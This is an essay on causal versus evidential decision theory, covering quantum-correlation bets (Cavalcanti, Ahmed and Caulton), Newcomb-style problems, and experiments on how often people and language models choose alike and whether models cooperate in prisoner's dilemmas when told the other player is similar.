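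Charlie's role causes a separate problem. Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, point out that Alice doesn't choose which buttons Charlie presses. For her, his choices are part of the state of the world, so she can take into account any correlation between his choices and the numbers on the marbles. They conclude that Cavalcanti's argument is invalid.

Whether this changes Alice's decision depends on what the machine predicted. Suppose it predicted only Charlie's buttons. If he was going to press red, it usually printed his red number on both of Alice's marbles. If he was going to press green, it usually printed his green number on her red marble and the opposite number on her green one. This produces an F of 2.83 whatever Alice presses, so causal decision theory tells her to play. But if the machine predicted only Alice's buttons, her causal probabilities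 still limit F to 2. We can avoid the problem by letting one person choose at both ends, as Ahmed and Caulton do in their bets.

### Agents who are nearly certain

Few physicists believe in superdeterminism, so a causal decision theorist might hope to avoid the bad bet by giving it a very low probability. Cavalcanti argues that this doesn't help. Suppose that she gives probability ε to the readings that limit F to 2, and 1 − ε to the others. Her expected value of F is then at most:

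2ε + 2√2 × (1 − ε)

If ε is 0.1, this is about 2.75. It is below 2.83 whenever ε is greater than zero, so Cavalcanti says Bob can always choose a threshold that the agent doesn't expect to reach but that entangled particles will pass.

This is a mistake, because the prize depends on whether F passes the threshold, not on its expected value. The same reading is correct for all the boxes, so the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to F being about 2.83 and 0.1 to its being about 2 or less, and she doesn't expect it to be near 2.75. She therefore has a 0.9 chance of passing 2.8, and playing is worth $900,000 to her. Bob can't change that value much by choosing another threshold between 2 and 2.83. She would prefer the sure $1,000 only if ε were greater than 0.999.

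Bob can repair the argument by raising the sure payment. If the prize is M, playing is worth at most about (1 − ε) × M to the causal decision theorist and almost M to the evidential one. Any sure payment between these amounts makes them choose differently. If the prize is $1 million, ε is 0.1 and Bob offers $950,000, the causal decision theorist accepts the offer, while the evidential one plays and gains about $50,000 more on average. Seeing other people win won't change the causal decision theorist's mind, because all four readings predict those wins.

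Ahmed and Caulton's bets also work by changing the price. They imagine a ticket that costs z and pays 1 if two results match. If an agent gives a match the causal probability x, she values the ticket at:

x × (1 − z) − (1 − x) × z = x − z

If x is less than 1, they can set z between x and 1, and she will refuse a ticket that always wins.

The conflict exists for every ε above zero, as Ahmed and Caulton claim, but its size depends on ε. In Bob's game, the causal decision theorist loses less than ε times the prize M by refusing. If ε is one in a million and the prize is $1,000,000, she loses less than a dollar. Bob would also need enough pairs of particles to make the chance of missing the threshold smaller than ε.

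One might say that we can ignore such improbable hypotheses. Cavalcanti considers the hypothesis that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. He says we can ignore it partly because *not* drinking the tea is just as likely to destroy the universe, so the two possibilities cancel out. He thinks there are better reasons to take superdeterminism seriously than the tea hypothesis. But in the repaired game, someone who ignored a one-in-a-million possibility would risk very little, even by her own causal probabilities.

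Cavalcanti noticed that a causal decision theorist's bets would reveal her opinion about the causes of quantum correlations, even though no experiment could show whether she was right. This is still true in the repaired game. If she plays when the sure payment is below $900,000 and refuses when it is higher, we can infer that her ε is 0.1.

### Bets with three settings

Ahmed and Caulton use two receivers, each with three settings and a display that reads "yes" or "no". When the receivers are on the same setting, their readings always match. When they are on different settings, the readings match 25 per cent of the time. Ahmed and Caulton consider eight hypotheses about why this happens and find a conflict with causal decision theory on three of them:

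- The particles carry instructions that are correlated with the settings, but the settings don't influence the instructions.
- There are no instructions, and the two readings are correlated with each other without any causal connection.
- Each reading is correlated with the setting of the other receiver, again without any causal connection.

The agent could avoid losing on the ticket by accepting that receivers on the same setting are certain to match. Ahmed and Caulton have a further bet for this case, which Schwarz explains in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)* using the version in Ahmed's book. You set the receivers to 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, then bet on either "same", which pays $2 if the readings match, or "different", which pays $1 if they don't. According to quantum mechanics, "same" is worth $0.50 and "different" is worth $0.75.

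The argument that causal decision theory favours "same" goes like this:

1. The receivers don't influence each other. So, on each run, the chance of a reading on one receiver doesn't depend on the reading or setting of the other.
2. If both are on the same setting, they are certain to match. Let x and y be their chances of reading "yes". Then xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1, which is possible only if x and y are both 0 or both 1.
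3. Each setting therefore has a definite answer on each run, which is the same for both receivers.
4. There are three settings but only two possible answers, so at least two settings have the same answer.
5. The probabilities of a match for the three pairs of settings therefore add up to at least 1.

If each pair has a 1/3 probability of matching, "same" and "different" are both worth about $0.67. If the probabilities are unequal, "same" on the pair most likely to match is worth at least as much as any bet on "different". Raising the prize for "same" to $2.10 breaks any tie. Causal decision theory then recommends "same", although quantum mechanics predicts that "different" will win three times as often and still be worth more.

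Ahmed and Caulton concede that many-worlds interpretations don't lead to this conflict. On these interpretations, every possible reading occurs, each in a different branch of the world. A plausible explanation is that the agent's choice of settings influences the proportion of branches in which the readings match when somebody compares them, and this influence needn't travel faster than light. Saunders (2025), in *Physical Probability in the Everett Interpretation and Bell Inequalities*, also argues that probability in many-worlds theory involves no action at a distance. He adds that Bell tests are powerful evidence for many worlds.

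### Should causal decision theorists use quantum probabilities?

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reply that causal and evidential decision theory recommend the same bets. They argue that these bets are not Newcomb problems, because an agent's choice neither influences the results nor provides evidence about them. On their view, causal decision theory uses the chance each outcome would have if the agent acted in a certain way. The experiments overwhelmingly support the chances given by quantum mechanics, so both theories should use those.

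William Harper and his co-authors think that the name "causal decision theory" has misled Ahmed. Harper and Allan Gibbard didn't use it when they set out the theory in 1978. In the reply to Ahmed, talk of causes stands in for talk of physical dependencies, and quantum mechanics suggests that some of these dependencies are lawlike without being causal.

Koberinski and colleagues also reject step 1 of the argument for betting on "same". Someone who thinks that the readings are correlated without a cause already denies that their chances are independent, but the argument requires her to accept that they are. Schwarz makes a similar objection. In his example, both receivers were on the same setting and the experiment is over, but you haven't seen the readings. Buying a ticket now can't influence whether they match. If chance measured only causal influence, we might have to say that the chance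 of a match was 1/2, even though the readings had to match and already do.

Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this objection, saying that the relevant chances may vary between runs and so need not equal the long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's theorem already allows for such variation. If the chances on every run obey the limit, their average does too, unless the settings are correlated with the variation. But that exception resembles the hypothesis about instructions correlated with the settings, so it doesn't help with hypotheses on which the settings are independent of anything in the particles' past.

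The claim that these are not Newcomb problems is too simple, however, because the agent's choice of settings is evidence about the readings, even if her choice of "same" or "different" is not. If she moves the receivers from settings 1 and 2 to the same setting, the probability of a match rises from 0.25 to 1. The reply therefore has to rely on its other claim, that causal decision theorists may use quantum probabilities.

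A good argument for this claim doesn't require acausal dependencies. In Bell tests, random devices determine the settings, as a proper intervention requires, and the rate of matching still changes with the settings. Unless superdeterminism is true, the settings therefore influence whether the results match, even if neither setting influences the result at the other end. Nobody can compare the results until light has had time to arrive from both ends, so this influence doesn't have to travel faster than light.

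This argument doesn't work for superdeterminism, on which the random devices aren't independent of the particles. Koberinski and colleagues reply that Ahmed and Caulton's instructions are noncontextual, meaning that each measurement has a fixed result whatever else is measured with it, and that a theorem of Bell, Kochen and Specker rules out noncontextual theories. But these bets involve only three settings on each receiver, and instructions that vary with the chosen settings can reproduce all the required frequencies, just as Bob's marbles do.

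A causal decision theorist who believes in superdeterminism therefore faces a kind of Newcomb problem. Cavalcanti notes that she can accept this and refuse to play. Lewis said the riches in Newcomb's problem "were reserved for the irrational", and she can say the same of Bob's million dollars. Someone who already takes two boxes may not find that conclusion much harder to accept.

### What keeps the two theories apart

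If causal decision theorists may count some lawlike correlations that aren't causal, an evidential decision theorist can ask why they should ignore others. For example, the laws of nature also guarantee that Alice and her exact copy will choose alike.

Koberinski and colleagues still want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In their small version, an open box contains $50 and a closed box contains either $1,000 or nothing. A tester put the $1,000 in the closed box if a personality test you took two days ago suggested you would take only that box. If the tester is right 60 per cent of the time, taking one box has an evidential value of $600 and taking both has an evidential value of $450. But they say giving up the $50 can't improve your chance of getting the $1,000.

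The difference seems to depend on whether something screens off the correlation. Once you know how the tester scored you, your choice tells you nothing more about the closed box. If entanglement correlations have no cause, nothing in the past screens off one result from the other. Causal decision theorists could therefore ignore only those correlations that facts outside the agent's influence screen off. They would still take two boxes and smoke despite the gene, but would bet on "different".

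By this standard, Alice should defect against an exact copy. If both are deterministic, their state when the copy was made and what each has experienced since determine what the copy will do, and Alice's choice adds nothing. But the same facts determine what Alice will do. The rule requires holding those facts fixed while she considers two options, even though the facts make one of the options impossible.

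Ahmed has raised this difficulty about predetermined choices with other examples. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts that these examples support evidential decision theory, but thinks that Newcomb cases support causal decision theory. He proposes a new theory to handle both kinds of case. It judges an option by how probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes that option and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is.

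Another possibility is that we have misunderstood how causation is related to rational choice. Price and Liu ask whether it is rational to do A to achieve B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A to achieve B. Causal decision theory, they say, seems to presuppose the first. If the second is right, and it is rational to choose settings to get matching readings, then the choice counts as a cause of the match. Ahmed and Caulton reply that on such a view it is hard to see how the two theories could ever disagree, or what would be gained by stating their shared advice in causal terms.

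## What experiments show about correlated choices in people and language models

Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do when her choice is correlated with something she can't affect. Experimenters have instead studied two factual questions: how closely the choices of separate agents match, and whether agents take such matches into account. An answer to one doesn't settle the other, because two runs of a program may nearly always choose alike without taking the match into account, and a person may act on a correlation that doesn't exist.

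### How often separate agents choose alike

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and language models to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things. A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that can answer written questions. The team recruited 301 people and put each question to each of 16 models 50 times under each of three conditions. In one, any valid answer would do. In the others, a reward depended on matching an unseen partner or on differing from one. The table gives the average probability that two respondents gave the same answer:

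| | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two runs of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Even when there was nothing to gain from matching, two runs of one model agreed about four times as often as two people did. The models could have given other answers, since two runs agreed only 12 per cent of the time when each model had to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random.

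Both people and models matched more often when they were rewarded for matching, by choosing answers that a partner was likely to think of. The models chose the number 1 in 5.8 per cent of their answers when they could name any positive number, and in 78.8 per cent when they had to match a partner's answer. This result doesn't yet show that people or models act on acausal correlations, because if Alice expects her partner to say "1", she should say "1" too under every decision theory. Telling the models that their partner was an exact copy raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by 2.0 when differing was rewarded, and neither change was statistically significant.

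### Why two runs of one model can differ

A language model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and a sampling routine picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs with the same input start with the same probabilities, but the random picks are separate. Once one pick differs, the runs are continuing different texts, so their later probabilities differ too. The runs are imperfect copies because they have the same probability of giving any particular answer but may give different ones.

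Suppose that a model cooperates in a certain prisoner's dilemma with probability 0.7. Two independent runs both cooperate with probability 0.49 and both defect with probability 0.09:

P(agree) = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

These runs are uncorrelated for someone who knows that the model cooperates with probability 0.7. Someone who doesn't know this probability can learn a little about one run from the other. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3, seeing the model cooperate in one run raises her probability that it will cooperate in the other from 0.5 to 0.58. That is still well below the 5/7 at which Alice's cooperation with her copy became worthwhile under evidential decision theory.

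Computers usually generate random picks from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Two runs with the same model, settings, input and seed will therefore give the same answer if the hardware does the arithmetic identically. The seed is a kind of shared randomness, like the program that chose a harbour for the two captains each night. A user can also remove the randomness by making the routine always take the most probable piece, and then two runs with the same input match without sharing a seed. Ballestero and colleagues tested a milder version of this by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the picks are. Two runs of a model then agreed more often in all three conditions.

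### Shared mistakes

Different language models often agree because both have found the right answer. To exclude such agreement, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

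Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Suppose one wrong option is tempting, and any model that errs picks it with probability 0.75 and each of the other two wrong options with probability 0.125. Two models that err independently will then give the same wrong answer 59 per cent of the time, even though they share only a tendency to pick the tempting option. The answer key can also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested chose the same "wrong" answer to one question, and 36 of them agreed on a "wrong" answer to each of six more, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test.

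### People who choose a good sign

In one of the best-known experiments on whether people act on such correlations, Quattrone and Tversky (1984, *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water, exercise, and then put the arm back in the water. They told some students that people who tolerate the cold better after exercise tend to live longer, and told others the opposite. As with the smoking gene, tolerance was supposed to be a sign of a long life, not a cause of it. The students' tolerance still shifted in the direction they had learned to associate with a long life. Exercise alone can't explain this, because the two groups changed in opposite directions.

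In a second experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Under the first theory, a student could imagine that if she voted, like-minded people would vote too. Under the second, her vote was no evidence of how the election would turn out. Her vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but more students said they would vote after reading the first. The students only reported what they would do, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have voted.

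The students seem to have reasoned like evidential decision theorists, but they may have been deceiving themselves. If a student keeps her arm in the water because she wants a good sign, her endurance is stronger evidence of her wishes than of her health. An evidential decision theorist has to take that into account, like the smoker who notices her craving, so the sign can reassure the student only if she doesn't notice that she is producing it.

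Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe self-deception as intervening on one's own behaviour and then treating the result as an observation. They proposed that people can do this only when it is unclear how much control they had, and tested the idea in four dot-tracking experiments. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when this seemed to predict the future quality of their skin, but their judgements of their own effort changed in the opposite direction. This misjudgement is hard to explain if they were openly choosing the act that gave the best news about their skin.

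Researchers disagree about what happens in such cases. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, contrast the view that one part of the self manipulates another part's beliefs with the view that people's wishes merely bias their judgement. The philosopher Alfred Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, criticises attempts to model self-deception on deceiving someone else. On either view, the cold-water result doesn't show that people would knowingly act on a correlation.

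### Knowing and not knowing the other player's move

People have less room for self-deception in a prisoner's dilemma, because they choose openly between two options. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, report that many people defect when they know the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or cooperate, but cooperate when they don't know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose the same act whatever you learned about something, you should also choose it before you find out.

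An evidential decision theorist might behave this way, since her choice can be evidence about the other player's move only until she knows that move. Shafir and Tversky instead think that people facing uncertainty often fail to work through each possibility in turn, and they explain choices in Newcomb's problem the same way. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

A wish to be fair would not explain the whole pattern, since a fair-minded person should be at least as willing to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated. Another possibility is social projection, the tendency to assume that other people will respond to a situation as we do. *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012) proposes that people cooperate to the extent that they make this assumption. Projection would explain why a player believes her choice indicates the other player's. She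 would still need something like evidential reasoning to treat that belief as a reason to cooperate, and the belief might be false.

In *Replication*, Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the same two psychologists' earlier experiments on hypothetical gambles and holiday bookings. Those choices involve no other player, so the results can't confirm or refute the finding about the prisoner's dilemma.

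### Telling language models that they are alike

Experimenters can vary what they tell a language model about its similarity to the other player. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The team instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other player's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten responses at each step, without having measured any actual similarity at this stage.

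When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With a stated similarity, they behaved as follows:

| Model | Behaviour as stated similarity rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Goes from always defecting to always cooperating |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperates most (70% of the time) at 80% similarity, and never at 100% |
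| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Always defects |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixes both options throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The six models in the first row began to cooperate every time at a similarity somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. Their written reasoning often included a calculation that assumed the other player would copy the model's choice with probability s and otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.5. A few responses assumed instead that a player who didn't copy would do the opposite, which makes defecting worth 3 − 2s and raises the threshold to 0.75. Whether 60 per cent similarity favours cooperating therefore depends on what the figure means.

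Kundu and colleagues tested whether the models responded to the payoffs as such a calculation predicts. Giving each player 3 extra points if the other cooperated lowered the first threshold from 50 to 20 per cent, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did begin to cooperate at much lower levels of similarity. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold unchanged, made no qualitative difference.

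GPT-5.4 mini usually reasoned like a causal decision theorist. In some responses, Claude treated complete similarity as a reason to defect, arguing that defecting is the dominant choice, so a player who reasons identically will also defect. This argument assumes that the shared reasoning ends in defection, which is what Claude was supposed to be deciding.

The team also tried four other games. In a three-player game where contributions to a common fund benefit everyone, DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. One likely reason is that a player needs two others to make the same choice. If each does so independently with probability 0.5, both do so only a quarter of the time. In chicken, most models already yielded about 90 per cent of the time, and almost any similarity score made them yield more often.

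### What the controls rule out

Almost all the models defected when nobody mentioned similarity, so their cooperation wasn't just a general habit of being helpful. They also didn't often say they wanted to help the other player. According to a separate language model's classification of their written reasoning, they regularly cited their own score and rarely the total for both players. However, written reasoning may not show what produced a choice.

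Other controls suggest that some models responded to the word "similar" rather than to evidence about the other player. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the team restated the same figures as percentages of *difference*, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0 per cent difference.

One control based the similarity score on coin tosses and die rolls. The instructions said that an outside process had generated a random sequence for each player and that the score was the proportion of places where the two sequences matched. The score therefore gave no information about how either player makes decisions. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when it was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but when it reached 100 per cent, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

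The team then calculated real similarity scores for five of the models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. One method counted how often two models gave the same answer. In the other, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged how similar the two models were. On a test of very difficult academic questions, the models' answers rarely matched, and models that saw those low scores averaged 1.02 points, close to the 1 point for mutual defection. When the models judged their own similarity from the same test, they gave much higher scores and averaged 1.62 points.

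High agreement between two models on a test may also be poor evidence that they will choose alike in a prisoner's dilemma. One test of moral judgement includes questions such as whether a surgeon should follow procedure or make a critical mistake. Almost any two models will agree about that, just as two strangers who both usually cooperate will often make the same choice. When told that they are completely similar, Gemini cooperates and GPT-5.4 mini defects, so the statement is false about the choice that matters most in the dilemma.

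### Why cooperation rates don't show what is rational

Players who received scores based on the moral test earned 1.73 points on average, much more than they would have earned if they had all defected. An evidential decision theorist may take this as support for her view, but a causal decision theorist will reply that each player who cooperated still gave up a point.

The experiment can't distinguish between the two theories because the team changed both players' instructions. A high similarity score was a common cause of both players' choices and of their higher earnings. If the team had instead overruled one run's choice after that run had read the instructions, the other run's choice would have stayed the same. Both theories predict this, so we can't use the number of players who cooperate to determine which theory evaluates a player's options correctly.

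We also cannot treat the models' choices as independent evidence for evidential decision theory. The models learned from human writing, which includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem and about cooperating with copies of oneself, so their reasoning may partly repeat philosophers' arguments. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. That might be because better reasoners see that the theory is correct, or because more capable models have absorbed more of its defenders' writing.
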